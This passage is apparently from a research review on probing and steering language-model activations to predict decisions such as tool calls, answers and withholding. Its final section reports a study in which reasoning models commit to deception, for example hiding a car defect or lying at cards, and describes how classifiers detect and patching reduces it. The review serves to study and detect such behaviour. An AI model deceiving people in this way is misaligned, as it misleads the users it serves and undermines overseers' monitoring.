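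The two DecisionDepth tests gave no usable results because the next-name probes did not train properly. In Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 probes reduced their error on the training data. In Qwen3-8B, one probe at each layer ended with a higher training error than it started with, close to the error from uniform guessing. A probe that has not learned its training data cannot show that the activations lack the information. The activations probably do contain it, because the simpler probe predicted Qwen3.5-4B's next name on the same task with 96.6% accuracy, though with the reasoning mode off and at selected tokens.

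Models tend to discuss lettered options in order, so a probe can partly predict the next letter without detecting which option the model is considering. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a next-letter probe trained on shuffled labels still scored 0.426, compared with 0.333 for guessing. The researchers did not count that test as support for their main result.

A decision may also be readable only late because the model makes it late. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained small networks to predict final answers from the activations of Qwen3-32B and of a Qwen2.5-7B model that they had trained on their 12 tasks. One task asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Prediction accuracy stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then exceeded 90%. Each occurrence flips the answer, so a model that counts step by step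 can't determine it before the end. On easier tasks, the activations gave a rough indication of the answer early in the reasoning.

Mistaking the next word for the decision is mostly a problem for probes placed inside the reasoning. Before the reasoning starts, the next word usually opens a sentence and names no candidate, and Ri and colleagues found that the first word revealed little about whether a model would refuse. The problem is greatest in designs like that of Wu and colleagues, whose main prompts stop at the quotation mark before a tool's name. The next word is then the decision itself, so no probe at that token can separate the two.

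### The correct answer

An accurate model's decisions mostly match the correct answers, so its errors show which of the two a probe predicts. Qwen3-8B answered 102 of the MMLU questions wrongly. On these, Han and colleagues' final-answer probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct letter 11.5% of the time, which is strong evidence that the probe had learned the model's choice.

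Other probes can recover the correct answer when the model gives a wrong one. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts that assign a word to each of two keys, such as "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2, and then ask for the value of KEY1. Filler text separates the assignments from each other and from the question. On trials where the model named the wrong word, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right one 73.9% of the time with 256 tokens of filler, against a chance level of about 2%. With 512 tokens, it did so 39.0% of the time. Whenever the probe was right on these trials, its output differed from the model's decision.

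Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes preliminary work on prompts that suggested a harmful purpose. With these prompts, a "correct answer" feature still favoured the right option in about 93% of cases, but Claude 3.5 Haiku chose that option in only 48.1%.

Reasoning that ends in a wrong answer can still contain the right one partway through. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) tests for this by patching activations from the reasoning into a run without it. Some activations from failed reasoning produced the correct answer, but they were less common than in successful reasoning. A randomly chosen successful run had a higher share of them than a randomly chosen failed run 82% of the time. In later experiments by Mehrafarin and Konstas, which included both kinds of run, patching produced the correct answer for an average of 17% of the reasoning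 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. A probe that finds the right answer mid-reasoning may therefore have found something the model never acts on.

Whether the model will be right is another separate label. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared it, on the same activations, with the model's decision whether to stand by its answer. Gemma 4 31B, with its reasoning mode off, first answered 2,000 four-option factual questions. A later prompt showed it each answer and let it either pass the answer to a user or say "I don't know". It withheld 15.3% of its answers.

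Kumaran trained two logistic regression probes on each layer's activations, recorded before the model received the second prompt. The table shows their best AUROCs.

| What the probe predicts | End of the question | Just after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model will withhold its answer | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Whether the answer is correct | 0.53 | 0.66 |

The choice to withhold an answer was thus highly predictable before the model was offered that choice, but Kumaran concludes that the signal largely emerges once the model has answered. However, the earlier reading comes from the end of the question's text, before the list of options, so the rise from 0.68 to 0.94 covers both reading the options and answering. A probe between the two would be needed to tell which matters more. A low score for withholding at the earlier point also doesn't show that the answer itself was still undecided.

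Some difference between the two rows is expected. Whether the model withholds an answer depends on its own processing, but whether the answer is correct also depends on facts that the model may lack, which no probe can read from its activations. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular at layer 38, with a cosine of −0.01, but unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly always are. The withholding probe's scores are more informative. They formed two separate clusters, and the smaller one contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the share that the model withheld.

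The same difference appeared in models' stated confidence. Across eight models, stated confidence predicted withholding better than it predicted correctness, by an average AUROC of 0.16. This gap could arise if a model simply withholds every answer below a certain confidence. Confidence would then predict withholding very well even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the probabilities of the answer options could explain. In the four models tested without reasoning, the remainder still predicted withholding, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness, at 0.49. A noisy estimate of correctness would not produce this pattern, provided the option probabilities capture most of the model's information about whether it is right.

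Correctness can be much easier to predict on other tasks. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe at the last token of the prompt predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. Such a probe may largely detect task difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, the activations added little to a baseline that included question difficulty, although they could still distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

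### The option letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to choose an option and then produce its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found that Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B do these two steps at different points. They tested both models on 2,365 four-option school science questions and on a simpler task of copying a colour named in the prompt. The models answered without written reasoning.

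The researchers trained four-way linear probes to identify the winning option at the line break after the last option and at the tokens of "Answer: (". In ordinary prompts the first option is always A, the second B and so on, so a probe that predicts "A" could be detecting either the option's position or its letter. The researchers then shuffled the letters, kept the options in the same order, and tested the same probes without retraining.

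Suppose the options become (C) white, (A) grey, (D) black and (B) brown, and white is correct. A probe that reads position will still predict "A", because it learned that label for the first option, while one that reads the letter will predict "C".

| Where the probe reads | Score for the position | Score for the letter |
|---|---|---|
| After the last option | high in middle layers | low in all layers |
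| At "Answer: (" | low close to the answer | near perfect in late layers |

The models appear to select an option as soon as they have read all the options, identifying it by its position in the list and attaching its letter only when they are about to answer. A probe at the line break can therefore show which option the model will give before it has represented that option's letter.

In a patching test, Wong and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that the four-way probe reads with the same part from another prompt. Patching at the line break hardly affected the answer, and only patching at the final bracket had a large effect. The early signal might influence the answer through a part of the activations that this probe does not read, or it might not influence the answer at all.

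The study also uses the same label for the model's choice and the correct answer, which is reasonable on easy questions but would fail on questions that the models often get wrong. It tested two fairly small models, so it can't show how general the two stages are. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) suggests a further step when a prompt uses unexpected letters. A version of Olmo 7B seemed to predict the usual "A" or "B" first and switch to the prompt's own "C" or "D" in later layers.

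How the model selects an option is less clear. Kamath and colleagues traced the attention heads that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer "B" on the World War II question. A feature that marks correct answers was active on the text of option B, and this feature caused heads at the end of the prompt to attend to that option. When the researchers suppressed the feature there and added it to another option, the model's answer shifted. In this account, the model evaluates each option as it processes it and later looks up the one marked correct. Wong and colleagues found a compatible signal at the line break after each option, where linear probes could detect whether that option was correct.

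The LessWrong post *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that marking each option as right or wrong as the model reads it cannot be the whole mechanism. Suppose a prompt asks which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, and the first option is "rock". The model cannot mark "rock" as right or wrong until it has read the second option, and activations at the first option cannot depend on later text. The same problem arises for every option when the options come before the question.

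Some models still do well when the options come before the question. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 98.6% of the school science questions correctly with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. The post's author listed the attention heads that contributed most directly to the right answer in this case and in two others with smaller Llama models. The lists were nearly identical for the two orders, which suggests that the models used much the same mechanism for both. If so, that mechanism cannot depend mainly on marks the models make while reading the options.

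The theoretical argument is sound, but it rules out correct-answer features only as a complete explanation. The evidence from attention heads is less decisive, because the same heads could attend to a mark when one is available and compare the options with the question when none is. The post also examines only cases with at least 90% accuracy in both orders, where marking options early is least likely to matter. On one set of questions the post left out, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 91.6% to 55.2% when the options came first.

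These results make the choice of label important for a probe at the pre-reasoning position. If the options always run from A to D, a probe trained on letters may succeed by reading the position of the option the model already favours. The same probe may fail when the letters change from prompt to prompt, because the model may favour an option before linking it to a letter. Cox and colleagues avoid this problem by using labels that record the answer behind each letter.

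## Testing whether the decoded signal causes the decision

A probe can read a value that doesn't affect the model's decision, as it did with the unused equations in Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic problems. To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the decision changes. They mostly do this by steering, which adds a vector to the activations, or by patching, which replaces activations with those from another run.

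### How steering and patching work

To steer a model, the researcher chooses a layer $l$, a direction $w$ (often the probe's own), a strength $\alpha$ and a set of token positions. When the computation reaches that layer, software changes the residual stream at each chosen position $t$:

$$\tilde{h}_t^{\,l} = h_t^{\,l} + \alpha w$$

The later layers process the changed activations, and the model writes its response as usual. In the two-number example from the first section, $w$ was (2, −1), and a run at (1.5, 2) scored 1, below the cut-off of 2.5 for a tool call. Adding half of $w$ moves the run to (2.5, 1.5), which scores 3.5, so the probe's prediction must flip. The experiment tests whether the model's decision flips too.

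Researchers can test whether a decoded direction affects a decision by adding a vector along that direction to the model's activations. If the decision changes, the direction can influence it. The model may still not rely on the direction in ordinary runs, because a large vector can push activations outside their normal range. A large vector can also change answers just by making the model less coherent, so researchers repeat the experiment with a random vector of the same length or a vector for an unrelated concept.

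Patching uses activations that the model produced itself. Mehrafarin and Konstas, for example, took the activations $h_i^{\,l}$ at one token of a written solution and put them in place of $z^{\,l}$, the activations at the last prompt token of a run without reasoning:

$$z^{\,l} \leftarrow h_i^{\,l}$$

The patch is the only change, and the model always picks the most likely token, so any difference in the answer comes from the patch. But the patch copies all the information in the activations from one run into the other, including the topic and the next word. To test the effect of a decision, the two runs should differ in little besides that decision.

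An accurate probe does not guarantee an effective steering vector. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, trained probes for several traits of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B acting as an agent. The probes for eagerness to use tools and for risk-taking read the same layer and were almost equally accurate. Adding the tool-use direction made the model call more tools on its own initiative, by 0.39 standard deviations, but adding the risk direction never had this effect. At its best setting, the risk direction did raise the share of scenarios in which the model called no tool at all from 38% to 70%, so it was not causally inert, as Yap describes it. The labels recorded whether a prompt was written to encourage or discourage the trait, so the risk probe may have learned the wording of the prompts.

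Other attempts have also failed. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, adding a probe's direction changed the model's behaviour no more than adding random directions did. The planned steering experiment in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* failed its own checks.

### Flipping yes-or-no answers

Cox and colleagues steered with the same directions that had predicted answers at the colon. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the opposite answer, using steering strengths from 2 to 20. They added the steering vector at every token after the prompt, throughout the reasoning and the final answer.

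For comparison, they steered with random vectors of the same length, perpendicular to the probe's direction. The probe's direction flipped more answers in every combination of model and task. The gap was widest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random vectors had less effect on these larger models.

The random vectors' flip rate generally levelled off at around 50%. A model so disrupted that it could only guess would also change about half of its answers on a balanced yes-or-no task, so damage alone could explain a flip rate of 50%, but not one far above it. At high strengths, many responses no longer contained a readable answer, and these do not count towards the flip rate. The comparison may slightly favour the random vectors, because their test questions included some that the model had answered wrongly, which may be easier to flip.

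Steering had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested, even on anachronisms, where the early probe had predicted the model's answers well. They suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model's answer depend more on its written reasoning. The chosen layer may also have been unsuitable, or the model may hold the same information in several places.

### False premises and unsupported conclusions

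When steering produced a wrong answer, Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge whether the reasoning contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed. They call the reasoning confabulation if a premise is false but the conclusion follows from it, and non-entailment if the premise is true but doesn't support the conclusion. Qwen 2.5 1.5B confabulated when it defended "telling on people" by equating it with whistleblowing, and concluded that it was appropriate. Gemma 2 2B showed non-entailment when it correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were.

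Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation is evidence against general damage, since the model has to produce falsehoods that fit its new answer. However, many of the flipped answers look like the result of damage. The researchers classified a sample of 200 twice. In the first round, 47 had only a false premise, 40 had only an unsupported conclusion and 108 had both. The share with both grew with steering strength. The two classifications matched for 81.5% of the sample.

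Cox and colleagues also argue that when the model's reasoning doesn't support its conclusion, the answer has changed without help from the reasoning. But the steering vector was still present when the model wrote its answer, so it may just have made the word "yes" or "no" more likely. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer. Steering can work by making a word more likely. According to the conference abstract of Wu and colleagues, most of its effect on tool choice came from the single direction that raises the probability of the first token of the tool's name.

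Steering can sometimes change a decision without acting on the answer itself. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) steers models towards emotions such as fear and measures their choices between gambles. In several tasks with Qwen3-4B, steering only during the reasoning had broadly the same effect as steering every generated token.

### Flipping tool calls

Esakkiraja and colleagues built a steering vector by taking the mean activation at the pre-reasoning position over runs with a tool call and subtracting the mean over runs without one. They added the vector to the model's activations on requests where it had not called a tool, and subtracted it on requests where it had. Each test used 100 requests that were not used to build the vector. They applied the vector while the model processed the prompt and at every token it generated.

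The table shows results at the strongest setting, which was 12 times the vector, or 30 times for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where activations are much larger. The last two columns give the average length of the reasoning with steering divided by the average length without it, so 2 means the length doubled.

| Model and benchmark | Steered towards | Flipped (%) | Flipped, reasoning off (%) | Length if flipped | Length if not flipped |
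|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | no call | 49 | 18 | 1.38 | 2.30 |
| | call | 62 | 29 | 1.75 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | no call | 26 | 20 | 1.79 | 1.78 |
| | call | 53 | 27 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | no call | 11 | – | 1.51 | 0.95 |
| | call | 21 | – | 1.05 | 1.40 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | no call | 58 | – | 2.02 | 2.18 |
| | call | 79 | – | 1.34 | 1.16 |

Stronger steering generally flipped more decisions. The exception was GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call, where the share of tool calls that the vector prevented stayed between 9% and 11% as its strength tripled.

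As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a direction that separates true from false in a set of logic problems. This flipped no decisions in any model or benchmark, so the flips in the table are probably not due to random token sampling or a general disturbance from steering. But the control covers only one unrelated direction, and a direction for something closer to tool use, such as how complete a request is, might also flip decisions.

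The reasoning usually grew longer when the decision flipped. With the vector added, Qwen3-4B's reasoning about "play baby Shark" includes the point that the request is about music, not volume, but still ends with the decision to set the volume to 100. With the vector subtracted, its reasoning about the salon in Pleasanton dwells on whether the city needs a state and runs to 2.87 times its normal length. The model then asks for more information instead of searching.

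Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered responses with the originals. They agreed on how to classify 161 of the flips towards a tool call. In 108 of these, the steered model invented facts, parameter values or user intentions, and in 48 it mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it on weak grounds. The two judges also agreed on 88 flips away from a tool call, of which only four relied on invented support, while 61 involved wavering or prolonged deliberation.

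Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the reasoning often rationalises the new decision, but their choice of requests probably contributes to this pattern. They added the vector only where the model had originally declined to call a tool, often because no tool fitted or information was missing. The model could hardly call a tool in these cases without inventing something or ignoring an obstacle. The judges also knew which way the vector pushed the model. Because the vector was active during the reasoning, the altered text may have led the model to call the tool, rather than justifying a decision it had already made.

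### Steering throughout the reasoning

Both studies took their directions from activations before the reasoning but kept adding them while the model reasoned. Their results show that these directions affect the decision, but not that the activations before the reasoning had already determined it. The added directions could have changed the decision gradually, with each sentence of the reasoning.

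On When2Call, the vector made Qwen3-4B produce a tool call in 62% of cases with reasoning on and 29% with reasoning off. With reasoning on, the vector acts on hundreds more tokens, and much of its effect may arise there. The vector may also fit the model less well with reasoning off, since it came from runs with reasoning on.

A more direct test would change the activations only at the pre-reasoning position. If the decision flipped, the state before the reasoning must have influenced it. The change could reach later tokens only through the first word of the reasoning or through attention heads that attend to that position. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes steering on prompt tokens as working mainly through what later attention heads retrieve.

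The researcher could then repeat the change but make the model continue from an exact copy of its original reasoning. If the decision still flipped, that would show that the change can affect the decision without altering the written reasoning. Kudo and colleagues ran a similar test with arithmetic and found no such effect from the patched value.

### Brief interventions

Zhu and Zhu (2026) ran the closest experiment to a one-time change at the pre-reasoning position in *One Token Can Be Enough*. They steered two Qwen3 and two OLMo 3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, starting at the last prompt token and stopping after one or five tokens. In one task, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and give the answer in plain text, without the box that models tend to put around it. Steering for one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering the whole response, even though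 the answer's format only becomes visible after the reasoning.

A brief change at the end of the prompt can therefore still affect the answer after the reasoning. But this task concerns the answer's format, not its content, and Zhu and Zhu cannot tell whether the effect persists through the altered activations or the altered text. In one of their examples, steering a single token made the model begin its response to a dangerous request with "Sorry", and it then refused. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes a case where early steering made "Let" the most likely first word and moved the model from answering directly to reasoning step by step.

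Yap compared steering during the prompt with steering during the response in 50 scenarios where an agent could ask the user for help or act on its own. The table shows the average number of calls per scenario.

| When the vector was present | Questions to the user | Other tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.04 | 0.30 |
| Prompt only | 0.24 | 1.16 |
| Response only | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Prompt and response | 0.12 | 2.10 |

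Steering only during the response had no statistically significant effect, and Yap concludes that the model commits to asking or acting while it processes the prompt. Steering only during the prompt increased tool calls, which is good evidence that the model's state at that stage influences what it does later. The conclusion about commitment is less secure, because 50 scenarios are too few to rule out a moderate effect during the response, and steering both stages produced the most tool calls. The vector also changed activations throughout the prompt, not only at its last token. Like Qwen3.5-4B, this model uses ordinary attention in only a quarter of its layers, so the result may not hold for other designs.

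*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) studies instructions that a model followed only with reasoning on or only with it off. It patches the prompt's activations between runs in the two modes, then lets the model write a complete new response. Patching restored success more often for instructions that call for precision than for those that call for planning, which fits the idea that some planning takes place in the written reasoning.

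None of these experiments changed only the activations at the pre-reasoning position and then checked whether a yes-or-no answer or a tool call flipped after full reasoning. That test is still needed to establish whether the signal the early probes found causes the decision.

The opposite approach is to disrupt the reasoning and see whether the answer survives. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) replaces the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a run without reasoning. It then measures how far the log-probability of the answer $y$ falls:

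$$\Delta = \max\left(0,\ \log P(y \mid \text{original run}) - \log P(y \mid \text{patched run})\right)$$

Making the same replacement at an equal number of random tokens outside the reasoning provides a control. If both replacements lower the answer's probability equally, the answer depends no more on the reasoning tokens at that layer than on other tokens.

### When other components compensate

Interventions on a single component can miss a cause when several components carry the same information. Suppose three attention heads each write 1 when the model is going to call a tool, and a later layer triggers the call if their sum is at least 1. Removing any one head leaves a sum of 2, and removing any two leaves 1, so the model still calls the tool. A researcher who removed the heads one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, although removing all three would prevent the call.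 Testing every combination of heads is impractical. Qwen3-4B, for example, has 1,152 heads, which form 662,976 pairs and about 254 million groups of three.

Other components can also change their output to compensate for a disabled one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer in a language model recalling facts led another layer to compensate. It also found that late feed-forward blocks normally lower the score of the model's most likely next word. If they lower it less after the disabled layer has already reduced that score, this makes up for part of the reduction. The compensation appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it to cope with missing parts.

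*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. It compares a head's direct contribution to the score of the next word with the change in that score when the head's normal output is replaced:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

If a head directly contributes 2.0 and removing that contribution lowers the score by only 0.5, self-repair is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but removing them still caused a small, noticeable change. Self-repair occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no later attention or feed-forward blocks to compensate for them.

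If changing activations at a single site doesn't change a model's answer, that is only weak evidence against a distributed decision. Li and colleagues removed the direction of the correct answer's token from one layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The largest effect was on a task that involves tracing connections in a graph, where 11 of 20 answers switched between right and wrong. The researchers suggest that answers to expert-level science questions are more distributed. But a weak effect at one layer could also mean that the direction plays no part in those answers. Changing several components together is one way to tell which explanation is right.

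### Resampling to find a commitment to deceive

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, intervened on groups of attention heads after first locating commitment through the text. They placed four reasoning models in five situations that reward deception without asking for it:

- a card player can lie about which cards it has put down
- a guide who is paid per instruction can send someone the long way through a maze
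- a financial adviser can recommend a poor product that pays a high commission
- a car seller can hide a defect
- a job candidate can invent a better offer

The rules of each situation determine whether an action counts as deceptive, so nobody has to judge the model's intentions. This makes the labels consistent but sometimes too broad, since any move off the shortest path in the maze counts as deception, even if it was a mistake.

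To measure how committed a model is after sentence $k$, the researchers keep the reasoning up to that point, sample $M$ = 50 continuations and count how many end in deception:

$$\hat{p}(k) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{continuation } j \text{ is deceptive}\right]$$

Since the text determines the activations, with enough samples this rate is the best prediction any probe could make from the same point. Unlike forced answering, resampling does not interrupt the reasoning. But a high rate does not mean the model has already stored its decision. A model that always reaches the right sum through written steps would have a rate of 1 for that sum before it had calculated anything.

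To save computing time, Merrill and Srivastava sampled after only some sentences. They first searched for the earliest point where the rate passed 0.5, then sampled more points where it rose most. They defined a deceptive commitment as a rise of more than 0.3 from one sentence to the next. With 50 samples, the standard error of such a difference is at most 0.10, so few rises this large should be due to chance.

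Such a rise occurred in 58% of the runs that ended in deception for R1-Distill Qwen-7B, 41% for R1-Distill Llama-8B, 26% for R1-Distill Qwen-14B and 16% for GPT-OSS-20B. On average, it came 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. In the remaining runs, the rate may have risen gradually or been high from the start. Merrill and Srivastava also kept only situations that produced both honest and deceptive runs. This excluded situations where a model always deceives, in which the decision is most likely to be settled before the reasoning.

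To find out whether a classifier could recognise these commitments in a new situation, the researchers trained classifiers on four situations and tested them on the fifth. The table shows the average AUROC. For word counts, it shows the better of two versions.

| Model | Word counts | Activations | Attention patterns | Attention and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.482 | 0.645 | 0.673 | 0.708 |
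| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 0.491 | 0.705 | 0.641 | 0.701 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 0.544 | 0.714 | 0.729 | 0.755 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 0.542 | 0.653 | 0.707 | 0.728 |

The activations come from the last layer at the last token of the text so far. The attention features combine all heads and layers. They describe how strongly that token attends to the current sentence compared with earlier text, how concentrated its attention is, and how these measures change between sentences. The attention features did better than the activations in three of the four models. The balance of attention between the current sentence and earlier text, and changes in that balance, were more informative than how concentrated the attention was.

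Word counts did little better than guessing, and Merrill and Srivastava conclude that commitment can't be detected from surface text alone. But people could often recognise it from the text. The share of examples that most human readers judged deceptive rose from 26% to 79% when the commitment sentence was included. When readers chose a sentence where the decision became clear, their majority choice matched the detected sentence 97% of the time. A text classifier that accounts for meaning might therefore transfer much better than word counts.

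### Patching groups of heads

To find the heads that support a deceptive commitment, Merrill and Srivastava compared the deceptive sentence with an honest continuation of the same reasoning. They estimated each head's importance by multiplying the difference between its activations in the two cases by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the deceptive sentence's probability is to that head. They then replaced the top-ranked heads' activations with those from the honest continuation, doubling the number of patched heads until the deceptive sentence's per-token probability fell by at least half.

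They selected the heads on the card game alone. The sets had 8 heads in R1-Distill Llama-8B, 32 in R1-Distill Qwen-7B, 64 in R1-Distill Qwen-14B and 128 in GPT-OSS-20B, between 0.8% and 8.3% of each model's heads. Patching these sets lowered the probability per token by 45.5% to 75.4% on new card games and by 30.7% to 77.3% in the four other situations. Random sets of the same size usually lowered it by less than 15%, but by about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B.

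This measure is the probability of one particular sentence, so it could fall because the model would word the same lie differently. Patching with deceptive sentences from other runs had a smaller effect in every model, which suggests that different wording does not fully explain the drop. A stricter control would use another deceptive continuation of the same reasoning.

Merrill and Srivastava steered R1-Distill Qwen-7B to test whether the decoded signal affects its behaviour. In each of five situations, they chose ten points just before a commitment where the deception rate was high. They added an honest-minus-deceptive direction at the selected heads for the next 50 tokens, then let the model continue normally. Deception fell in all five situations, from an average of 63.0% to 51.9%. They regard this as a lower bound on what steering could achieve, because the model can commit to deception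 again once the steering stops.
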